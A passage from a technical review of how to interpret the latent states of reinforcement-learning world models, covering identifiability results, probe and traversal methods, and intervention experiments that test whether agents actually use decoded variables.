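The cart part also helps to predict the angle. Together, the two parts give an average score of 0.97 over position and angle. Neither score can exceed 1, so the angle score must be at least 0.94, compared with 0.80 from the pole part alone. The policy receives both parts, so it loses no information, but "the pole part" is a less accurate name than the pictures suggest.

The bottom row of the table is more worrying. The distractor part is supposed to be irrelevant to the reward, yet it predicts the angle of the agent's own pole with an R² of 0.47, better than the cart part does. Correlation between the distractor and the agent's pole is an unlikely explanation, since the distractor's true state explains only 5 per cent of the pole part's variance. More likely, the distractor part holds a faint copy of the agent's pole. The copy accounts for little of the part's variance (0.12), but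 a decoder can still read it if it contains little noise.

When Liu and colleagues traversed this part, they labeled it only as the distractor cartpole. A redundant copy of the relevant information that the shared decoder ignores would produce both this clean picture and the high R². Liu and colleagues conclude that the true variables "can be clearly identified". The scores support that conclusion for the light and for the two reward-relevant parts taken together, but not for the border between cart and pole. They also don't support the claim that the irrelevant part is free of relevant information.

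### The joint positions in Denoised MDP

Wang and colleagues used their model, Denoised MDP, to train policies, and also tested whether it helps with a supervised task, predicting the positions of a robot's joints from an image. Denoised MDP did better than the alternatives on this task.

This training also fine-tunes the encoder, so unlike a probe, it doesn't test what the frozen latents contain. Suppose the frozen latents contain nothing about the elbow's angle. A probe on them would get an R² of 0. But the encoder's early layers may still respond to the edges of the arm, and fine-tuning can route that information to the output within a few updates. The final score could then be excellent even though the agent's latent state never contained that angle.

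The test measures how good a starting point the encoder is for learning joint positions. An encoder that already separates the arm from the television is probably a better starting point. The natural comparison is an untrained encoder of the same design, fine-tuned on the same images.

To measure content, a researcher would have to freeze the encoder and train one probe on the controllable part $x$ and another on $y$. If the probes can predict the joint positions from $x$ but not from $y$, the labels are right, at least for the arm. The same test would be worth running on TIA, whose noise video sometimes contained the robot.

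### What block-wise identifiability guarantees

A high R² describes one trained model. Liu and colleagues' theorem on block-wise identifiability is about what IFactor must learn under ideal conditions, where each learned part is a one-to-one function $h$ of its true part:

$$\hat s = h(s).$$

The proof uses actions and rewards to sort the variables. Actions change the distribution of only the controllable variables, which identifies the two controllable parts as a group. Only the reward-relevant variables affect future reward, which identifies the two reward-relevant parts as a group. The overlap between these groups is the controllable, reward-relevant part, and the other three parts follow by elimination.

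The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The arrows in IFactor's graph are correct, and variables influence each other only from one time step to the next, never within a step.
- The image and the total future reward together determine the whole state and whatever else influences that reward. The function that connects them is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The way the image and the reward respond to the state varies enough from one state to another. A purely linear relationship fails this test.
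- Every combination of the true variables can occur, though some may be rare.

Liu and colleagues name the first assumption as their main limitation, since a slow camera can capture a cause and its effect in the same frame. They consider the second reasonable. In Cartpole, though, a single frame doesn't show how fast anything moves, and total future reward is one number, which isn't enough to determine the speeds of both the cart and the pole. If the state includes these speeds, as it does in the mechanics, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to single frames of this task.

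The theorem also applies only to a model that fits the data perfectly. A real model fits imperfectly, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much the parts can mix in that case. The Cartpole scores are therefore better evidence about the trained model than the theorem.

### A part rotated by 45 degrees

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers whole parts and says nothing about single variables. Suppose that one true part consists of the car's speed $s_1$ and its sideways position $s_2$, independent and scaled to a variance of 1. The learned part might be

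$$\hat s_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat s_2 = \frac{-s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2},$$

which is the true part rotated by 45 degrees. The rotation can be undone exactly, so R² is 1 in both directions and the part counts as perfectly identified.

Solving for the true variables gives

$$s_1 = \frac{\hat s_1 - \hat s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad s_2 = \frac{\hat s_1 + \hat s_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Raising $\hat s_1$ by 1 while holding $\hat s_2$ fixed therefore raises both the speed and the sideways position by 0.71. A traversal would show only the change in sideways position, because a still image doesn't show speed. The viewer would label the variable "sideways position", and anyone who used it to move the car sideways would also speed the car up.

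Scoring single variables exposes the problem, because each learned variable explains only half the variance of each true one. This scoring requires a grid with one row and one column per variable, instead of one per part.

A rotation is one of the milder cases, because the same step has the same effect from every starting frame. Block-wise identifiability permits any one-to-one function, including nonlinear ones. Under a nonlinear function, raising $\hat s_1$ might mostly change the speed in one starting frame and mostly the position in another.

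### Why images alone can't fix the meaning of a variable

Even a better training method can't find the unrotated variables from images alone without extra assumptions.

Let $D$ be a decoder that produces the right images from two independent standard normal variables $s$, and let $Q$ be the rotation by 45 degrees. Define another decoder by

$$D'(\hat s) = D(Q^{-1}\hat s), \qquad \hat s = Qs.$$

For each frame, $D'(\hat s)$ and $D(s)$ are the same image. The rotated variables are also independent and standard normal. The two models therefore fit the images equally well, however many are collected, even though each rotated variable mixes two of the original ones.

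The same argument works for other continuous distributions, because any continuous variable can be stretched until it is normally distributed. One can stretch independent variables this way, rotate them, and undo the stretching. The resulting variables have the same distribution as the originals but are still mixed.

This is a central point of *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019). *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan et al., 2026) cites that paper for the general rule that nonlinear observations don't identify the latent variables without additional assumptions or signals.

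The result still allows a β-VAE to learn separate variables, and the replication on dSprites found several that looked separate. But their separation must come from something other than the images, such as the design of the network or the form of the training loss, and these may not separate the variables in another dataset. World models also receive actions, rewards and the order of the frames. IFactor uses this extra information to separate the parts of its state, but the ambiguity remains within each part.

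### Can a model without a decoder recover the true variables?

Three results from 2026 show, each under its own assumptions, that latent states learned without reconstruction can be identifiable. They contradict Liu and colleagues, who claimed in 2023 that such states are not identifiable because, without reconstruction, the function that mixes the true variables is no longer invertible. If that claim were true in general, JEPAs such as LeWM could not have a comparable identifiability guarantee.

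Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied LeJEPA, the method from which LeWM took its regulariser. LeJEPA pulls the latents of related views together, for instance two neighbouring frames, and keeps the distribution of all latents standard normal. Let $h(z)$ be the latents that the encoder computes from the image of the true state $z$, and $z'$ the true state in the other frame. Training minimises

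$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

If the true variables are independent and standard normal, and each has the same correlation $\rho$ between the two frames, then the loss reaches its minimum exactly when $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The reason is that nonlinear features are less stable over time. Any latent variable splits into a linear component, a quadratic one, a cubic one and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of its variance. Its correlation between the two frames is

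$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear latent has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half quadratic has only $0.45 + 0.405 = 0.855$. Pulling the frames together therefore removes every nonlinear component. The constraint on the distribution stops the encoder from dropping or duplicating a variable.

This shows that the claim of Liu and colleagues is too broad. How the camera turns a state into an image doesn't depend on whether the model has a decoder. Without reconstruction, something else must make the latents keep every variable, and in LeJEPA the constraint does that. The claim may still be right about the methods they had in mind, which lack such a constraint.

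The guarantee is stricter than IFactor's in allowing only a rotation instead of any one-to-one function. But the rotation applies to the entire state, so it can mix the car with the scenery, whereas IFactor's theorem separates reward-relevant variables from irrelevant ones.

### Real trajectories break the assumptions

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that the normal distribution is the only one in the class of worlds they consider for which this kind of training always recovers the variables up to a rotation. They tested the practical consequences on Reacher, whose arm has two joint angles.

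When pairs of angles were drawn from a normal distribution and rendered as images, linear regression gave an R² of 0.95 for values of $\rho$ from 0.90 to 0.99. When the pairs came from 10,000 episodes of a reinforcement-learning agent, the R² for predicting the latents from the angles never exceeded 0.5, and it was negative for frames one, two or four steps apart.

Prediction worked better in the other direction. With frames eight steps apart, the latents predicted the two angles with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78. The latents therefore contained much of the information about the angles, although they were not a linear function of them. Kernel regression, as used in IFactor's tests, might have given the same latents considerably higher scores.

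Several assumptions fail at once in the real trajectories, as Klindt and colleagues point out. The angles aren't normally distributed, one joint moves more slowly than the other, and angles wrap around. Neighbouring frames may also be too similar. Klindt and colleagues bound the recovery error when training falls short of the minimum loss by a gap $\delta$. The main term is

$$\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

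For $\rho = 0.99$, a gap of only 0.01 allows an error of about 0.5, because the nonlinear features are then nearly as stable as the linear ones.

### Adding actions

LeJEPA's theorem has no actions in it. Zhang and colleagues extend it to a world in which the next state is linear in the current state and the action, with normally distributed noise $\xi_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t.$$

The image must still determine the state. If two conditions hold, the best encoder and transition model then provably recover the state and the average effect of each action, up to a common rotation.

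The first concerns predictability. For every direction in the space of true states, consider the share of the next state's variance that the current state and action predict. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest such share and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest, the condition is

$$\lambda_{\min} > \lambda_{\max}^2.$$

A nonlinear function of the most predictable variable can have a predictability of up to $\lambda_{\max}^2$, so this condition makes every true variable more predictable than any nonlinear alternative. Distractors can easily violate it. If a slow background has a predictability of 0.95 and a robot arm has 0.5, a nonlinear function of the background can reach 0.90, well above the arm. The theorem then no longer rules out an encoder that represents the background in several ways instead of representing the arm. LeWM's failure on DROID, where the encoder stored the room and not the arm,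 looks similar. The condition is sufficient but apparently not necessary, since the errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments changed smoothly across the boundary where it stops holding.

The other condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. If the policy always chooses the same action in a given state, say $a_t = Kz_t$, we can estimate only the sum $A + BK$ from the recordings, not the action's separate contribution. Adding a little random exploration with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes the action's effect identifiable in principle. But Zhang and colleagues construct a model whose error on freely chosen actions is $1/\sigma^2$ times its excess error on the recorded ones, a factor of 100 when $\sigma = 0.1$.

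The same condition matters for IFactor's labels. When the previous state determines the action, knowing the action adds no information beyond that state, so the recordings contain no evidence about which variables are controllable.

### Undoing the rotation

*DSReg* starts from latents that are correct up to a rotation and looks for the rotation that separates the variables. It can't find this rotation from the distribution of the latents, so it uses the observations. It assumes that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed values, which the paper calls Structural Diversity. A mixture of two variables affects everything that either variable affects, so mixing makes the connections between latents and observed values less sparse.

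Take two observed values, one of which depends only on $s_1$ and the other only on $s_2$, each with a slope of 1. The tables of slopes before and after a rotation by 45 degrees are

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}
\quad\text{and}\quad
\begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71\\ 0.71 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The absolute values of the slopes add up to 2 for the unmixed variables and 2.83 for the mixed ones, so a search for the smallest sum finds the unmixed variables. To estimate the slopes, DSReg picks many frames, takes the nearest neighbours of each in latent space, and fits a linear regression from latents to observations within each neighbourhood. It then chooses a single rotation for all the neighbourhoods. DSReg trains no image decoder, although each regression acts as a small linear decoder near one frame.

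Under the further assumption that no effects cancel exactly, the paper proves that the sparsest solution recovers each true variable, apart from order and sign. In tests with encoders trained from pixels, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted to the true labels. It also came close to the maximum score on a version of 3D-Shapes with normally distributed properties. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

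The assumption about distinct effects allows one variable to affect everything another does and more, as overall brightness does. But the assumption can fail for raw pixels. If a ball can go anywhere in the image, its horizontal and vertical positions both affect every pixel, so the set of affected pixels can't distinguish them. DSReg users can choose other observed quantities for the regressions, and that choice may determine whether the method works.

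The variables are also unlabeled, so a researcher still has to find out which one represents the position of the cup and which the position of the knife. In a simulator, the researcher can do this with a regression on the true values. Otherwise, the researcher has to train a decoder on the frozen latents and traverse each recovered variable, and both methods carry their usual risks.

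## Does the agent use what the decoder shows?

Even a correctly labelled variable may have no effect on what the agent does. A decoded picture shows information in the latent state, but the agent's behaviour depends on the policy, which is a separate network trained on a different objective.

Suppose that a Cartpole model has three latent variables: the pole's angle $\theta$, its angular speed $\omega$ and the greenness $g$ of a light. The decoder draws the angle and the light. A policy that balances the pole might push the cart with the force

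$$F = k_1\theta + k_2\omega.$$

| Variable changed | Decoded image | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Angle $\theta$ | changes | changes |
| Angular speed $\omega$ | stays the same | changes |
| Greenness $g$ | changes | stays the same |

A traversal of $\omega$ produces a row of identical images, so a viewer may conclude that the variable encodes nothing, even though the agent needs it to balance the pole. The images from a traversal of $g$ clearly show a feature that never affects the agent's actions.

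More generally, a small change $\delta$ to the latent state $s$ changes the image and the action by about

$$\Delta D \approx J_D(s)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta \pi \approx J_\pi(s)\,\delta,$$

where $J_D$ and $J_\pi$ are the tables of slopes of the decoder and the policy. Nothing in training ties these tables together, so one change can be zero while the other is large.

Probes have the same limitation. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a network trained without reinforcement learning to solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes recovered many task variables from its internal states. But removing the directions the probes found changed the network's behaviour about as little as removing random directions, and far less than intervening on whole states.

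### Reading the action instead of the image

The direct test follows the steps of a latent traversal but replaces the decoder with the policy $\pi$, the critic $V$ and the reward predictor $\hat r$:

1. Encode a frame, together with its history, to get the latent state $s$.
2. Change the chosen latents by $\delta$ and hold the others fixed.
3. Run all three networks on both $s$ and $s + \delta$.
4. Record the differences.
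5. Repeat with random changes of the same size, and from many starting frames.

The differences are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{action:}\quad & \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s+\delta)\big)\\
\text{value:}\quad & V(s+\delta) - V(s)\\
\text{reward:}\quad & \hat r(s+\delta) - \hat r(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

Comparing the two action distributions, instead of one sampled action from each, keeps the policy's own randomness out of the result.

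The predicted reward, value and action may not all change together. In the noisy RoboDesk, the television's video affects the reward, but the agent can't control the video. The predicted reward should therefore change with the video while the action stays the same. If the car ahead brakes, the immediate reward may not change, but the value falls and the policy should brake too. Moving an obstacle slightly to one side of the middle of the road may reverse the steering but leave the value almost unchanged. The critic only helps to train the policy, so a variable that affects the value but not the action doesn't directly influence a trained agent's actions.

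A change in the agent's action is more convincing if the new action fits the edited state. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes the standard for such interventions, which is that the policy should change consistently, as if the state of the world had changed. In a simulator, a researcher can render the scene with the car ahead in the left lane, record the agent's action, and check whether editing the latents to move the car there produces the same action.

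These outputs are easy to record. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a DreamerV2 agent imagines 50 steps, and its predicted rewards, actions and state values are available alongside the decoded frames. Such records show which values accompany which scenes, but a researcher still has to change individual latent variables to find out which one is responsible.

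Some agents have no policy network and choose actions by searching through imagined futures. For these agents, the researcher can record the first action of the chosen plan. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) intervenes on each of its model's learned factors to test whether prediction and planning use that factor.

### When the architecture already gives the answer

IFactor's policy receives only the reward-relevant variables $s^r$, which the reward-irrelevant variables can't influence. Changing the irrelevant variables therefore can't alter any current or later action, even if it changes the decoded image.

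Background or camera movement in $s^r$ is therefore more serious than task information in the irrelevant parts, because it can change what the agent does. In the modified Cartpole, the distractor part predicted the angle of the agent's own pole with an R² of 0.47, but the policy never receives this copy, so it does no harm as long as $s^r$ also contains the angle. When IFactor's parts are decoded separately, a television in the picture from $s^r$ is more worrying than a robot in the picture from the irrelevant parts.

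In Denoised MDP, changing $z$ does not change the current action but may still affect the next one, because the encoder uses the previous $z$ when it infers the next $x$. The test therefore has to run for more than one step.

Dreamer needs a longer test for a similar reason. *VIGOR* (2026) explains that a disturbance in the camera image can change $z_t$, and therefore the current action, and then enter the memory and affect later states.

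Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, traced this route in DreamerV3. They edited the distribution from which the model draws $z$, let the model continue on its own, and then restored one half of the state to the value it would have had without the edit. Restoring $z$ left most of the later effect in place, while restoring $h$ removed it, so an edit to the random half $z$ persists mainly through the memory $h$.

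### How large a change, compared with what?

A large enough change in any direction will disturb a neural network, so the size of $\delta$ should come from real data. Yao and colleagues measured how far the activations their models predicted were from those computed from the real frame. They limited the length of their edits to the 90th percentile of these distances. In a traversal, the equivalent is the distance between the latents of two real frames that differ in the property under study.

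Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, used smaller steps. They worked with a recurrent world model of two moving objects and set the step $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of the length of an edit that changes an object's velocity. Then they moved the state both ways along each direction $d$ and measured the average effect on the predicted future $G$:

$$\frac{\|G(s+\varepsilon d) - G(s)\| + \|G(s-\varepsilon d) - G(s)\|}{2\varepsilon}.$$

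Replacing $G$ with the policy's output gives a measure of how strongly actions depend on $d$. But the effect of a small step doesn't always predict that of a large one. Chen and Liu extrapolated from the slopes at the unedited state to the full edit, and the errors were substantial. In two of their three trained models, the slopes also changed clearly over the course of the edit. Several step sizes are therefore worth trying.

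The comparison with random directions is just as important. For a vector $\eta$ of independent standard normal numbers,

$$\delta_{\text{random}} = \|\delta\|\,\frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|}$$

has the same length as the edit but points in an arbitrary direction. If some latents vary much more than others, the researcher should first rescale them all to the same variance. Otherwise, the random change could push a nearly constant variable far outside its normal range and produce a misleadingly large effect.

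An experiment on the Atari game Breakout shows why this control is necessary. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) shifted the hidden states of IRIS, a transformer world model, along directions found by linear probes. The bigger the shift, the more the model's predictions changed, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball's position and the paddle's. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

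However, almost any direction would give a correlation that high. Zhang measured the change in predictions with a KL divergence, which for small shifts grows with the square of the shift. For evenly spaced shifts $\alpha$ between 0 and some maximum,

$$\operatorname{corr}(\alpha, \alpha^2) = \sqrt{15/16} \approx 0.97.$$

The correlation is therefore weak evidence of whether the probe's direction is special. Shifts along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifts along the ball's, which is more informative. Shifts of the same length in random directions would show whether the ball's smaller effect is more than what any shift of that size would cause.

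Yao and colleagues included random directions matched in length and separated mistakes of size from mistakes of direction. Their reference edit replaced the model's predicted activation with the one computed from the real frame, and they shortened it to the length of the edit under test. On DIAMOND, a world model that generates images by diffusion, even the reference direction did little at the length of one method's edits, so those edits were mostly too small. On DreamerV3, the shortened reference still improved predictions of the survival game Crafter, while another method's edit of the same length made them worse, so that edit's direction was wrong.

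Their results also give reason for caution about using probes to edit. One of their methods calculates the edit directly from a linear probe. The table gives the edit's average effect on DreamerV3's next eight predictions, scored from 0 to 100 against the real frames.

| Task | Edit calculated from a probe | Reference edit |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | +0.19 | +1.24 |
| Cartpole | −0.03 | +0.92 |
| CoinRun | −0.07 | +1.20 |

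None of the three effects of the probe's edit differs clearly from zero. The method did better on Crafter with STORM, a transformer world model, where it added 2.06 points. All these scores concern predicted images, so they measure how an edit affects the world model's predictions, not the agent's actions.

### New policies for the noisy RoboDesk

A researcher can also train new agents on selected parts of the state, instead of editing the state of a finished agent. Liu and colleagues did this with IFactor on the noisy RoboDesk. They used the trained encoder to turn each camera image into latents, then trained new policies on different combinations of the four parts of the latent state. They used Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no world model. Each policy was a four-layer network with 256 units per layer.

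| Input of the new policy | Latent variables | Result and explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable, reward-relevant ($s^{ar}$) | 150 | worse: too little information |
| All reward-relevant ($s^r$) | 200 | best |
| $s^r$ and the controllable, irrelevant part | 250 | worse: surplus information |
| All four parts | 300 | worse: surplus information |

The first two rows support Liu and colleagues' argument that a policy needs the reward-relevant variables outside its direct control. But Denoised MDP's policy uses only the controllable part of its state and did about as well as IFactor on this task, so the rows don't settle the dispute between the two approaches. The two models also define the controllable part differently. Denoised MDP has to put every reward-relevant variable that responds to the agent into $x$, including positions that IFactor may classify as not controllable within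 one step.

The lower two rows need a different explanation. Extra inputs can't harm the best possible policy, which could give them zero weight, so they can only make that policy harder to find. The experiment ran for a million environment steps, and the gap might shrink with more training. The number of extra variables may also matter more than their content, which could be tested by adding 50 latents taken from random other frames. If these slowed learning as much as the controllable, irrelevant part did, the result would provide little evidence about the television's green hue, which the traversals had found in that part.

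Liu and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that $s^r$ is both minimal and sufficient. It is good evidence that $s^r$ is sufficient. Showing that $s^r$ is minimal would also require removing variables from within it, but the only smaller set in the table drops a whole part at once.

### Enough for a new policy, or used by the old one?

Training a new policy on one part of the state shows whether that part contains enough information to learn the task, but not whether the original policy uses it. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ both store the exact position of the car ahead, and the original policy uses only $u$ to steer. A new policy trained on $v$ would do just as well, even though changing $v$ doesn't affect the original agent. The original policy can also use information that the task doesn't require. For example, it might brake whenever the music is loud because loud music accompanied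 fast roads in training, while a new policy trained without the volume could drive equally well by using the speed.

To test the original policy, a researcher can replace $v$ at every step with its value from another frame chosen at random and let the agent act. If the score doesn't fall, the agent can do without $v$. This may be because $u$ contains a copy of the same information, so the researcher should also replace $u$ alone, and then both together.

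New policies can also fail for reasons unrelated to the latent state. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* freezes the final world models of five agents and trains a new policy entirely inside each one. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, STORM's original policy scored 18.7 and its new one scored −21.0. DreamerV3's score fell from −5.5 to −20.9, and its new policies did worse than the originals in 23 of 26 Atari games.

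STORM's original policy acts on latent states and scored 18.7 in Pong, which requires tracking the ball, so the encoder's latents must have contained the ball's position in some form. The new policy learned from imagined futures, where errors in the transition model can accumulate. Generated images from the five models showed disappearing balls and paddles, impossible rebounds and failures to respond to actions. On RoboDesk, by contrast, the new policies learned from real camera images passed through the encoder, so errors in imagined futures could not affect them.

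### An attempt to move objects in Push-T

JEPA world models usually have neither a policy network nor an image decoder of their own. In the blog post *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli describes editing LeWM's encoder while it processed images from Push-T, where a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. The aim was to move the arm or the block in the latent state without changing anything else.

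To measure the result, orikabeli trained five small networks to predict the arm's position and the block's position and angle from the latents. Each network had an R² of at least 0.984 on held-out frames. A small image decoder served as a visual check. The main measure was selectivity, which compares the shift in the intended property with the shifts in the others. A selectivity of 1 means all the properties shifted about equally.

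Adding a direction found by linear regression moved the arm smoothly, by 60 to 340 pixels, and the decoded scene stayed coherent. Copying parts of the encoder's activations from a second frame reached a selectivity of 5.49 for moving the arm left, but only if the block had the same angle in both frames. A third method did not produce a selective edit. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

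With every method, edits that changed the block's horizontal position moved the arm by nearly as much. According to the post, this happened because the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the encoder never had to separate the two, and no edit to the trained model could separate them.

The first half of this is plausible, and *Do-JEPA* (2026) likewise notes that interventions can identify causes that observation alone can't. But the second half goes too far. The small networks could decode the positions of both the arm and the block accurately from the same latent, so the encoder distinguishes frames that differ only in the block's position. A researcher could move the block alone by rendering such a frame, encoding it and substituting the complete latent. The experiment shows that three convenient methods failed to find this change. Training on independently placed arms and blocks,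 which orikabeli suggests as a next step, would test the explanation about the data.

In the early layers, information that was easy to read was hard to edit. The block's horizontal position had an R² of 0.73 after the first of the encoder's 12 layers, against about 0.20 for an untrained encoder, but selectivity stayed near the level of random edits until layer 9 and jumped at layer 10. Because only the small networks and the decoder received the edited latents, the experiment doesn't show whether LeWM's planner would have chosen different actions. Running the planner from the edited latent and recording its first action would test this.

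Chen and Liu had more success with a related problem in an earlier paper, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026). There too, they required an edit to change its target without corrupting the rest of the state. Their model of two moving objects has a recurrent state of 192 numbers. An edit confined to four directions in that state changed one object's velocity and redirected the model's predictions for the next 12 steps. An ordinary traversal might miss this edit completely.

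The useful directions also changed over time. Chen and Liu found that after one step, only 0.8 to 13.7 per cent of the edit's squared length still lay in the original four directions. When they used the model's derivatives to calculate where those directions should have moved, the new directions contained 86.9 to 97.4 per cent. A direction in a recurrent memory that represents velocity at one step may therefore represent something else at the next.

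### From probes to behaviour in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, traced information from a probe to an agent's behaviour. Their agent is model-free, so it has no world model that predicts future states. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. Each layer of the agent's recurrent memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

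Linear probes on these numbers predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both describe the agent's future behaviour, so a decoder could reconstruct the current image perfectly without showing them. Probes on the agent's observation did much worse, which suggests that the agent had computed this information itself.

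Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent takes the short one by default. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route. They also added a vector for the first move of the long route until the agent had made that move. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

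They used 200 levels of each type and compared the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar length. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five sets of vectors, with the standard deviation after each.

| Memory layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
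| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The comparison with random vectors makes this a much stronger result than the success rates alone. Random vectors redirected the agent in about 30 per cent of the levels with two routes for the agent, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route makes the long one more attractive. The comparison also shows that the 56.2 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer is less impressive than it looks on its own. A single random vector is not enough, because some sets worked far better than others, as the large standard deviations show.

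The same procedure would suit a Dreamer agent, whose policy takes the latent state directly as input. A researcher could use a probe to find the direction for the position of the car ahead, shift $h_t$ and $z_t$ along it at every step, and check whether the agent brakes for a car that isn't there.
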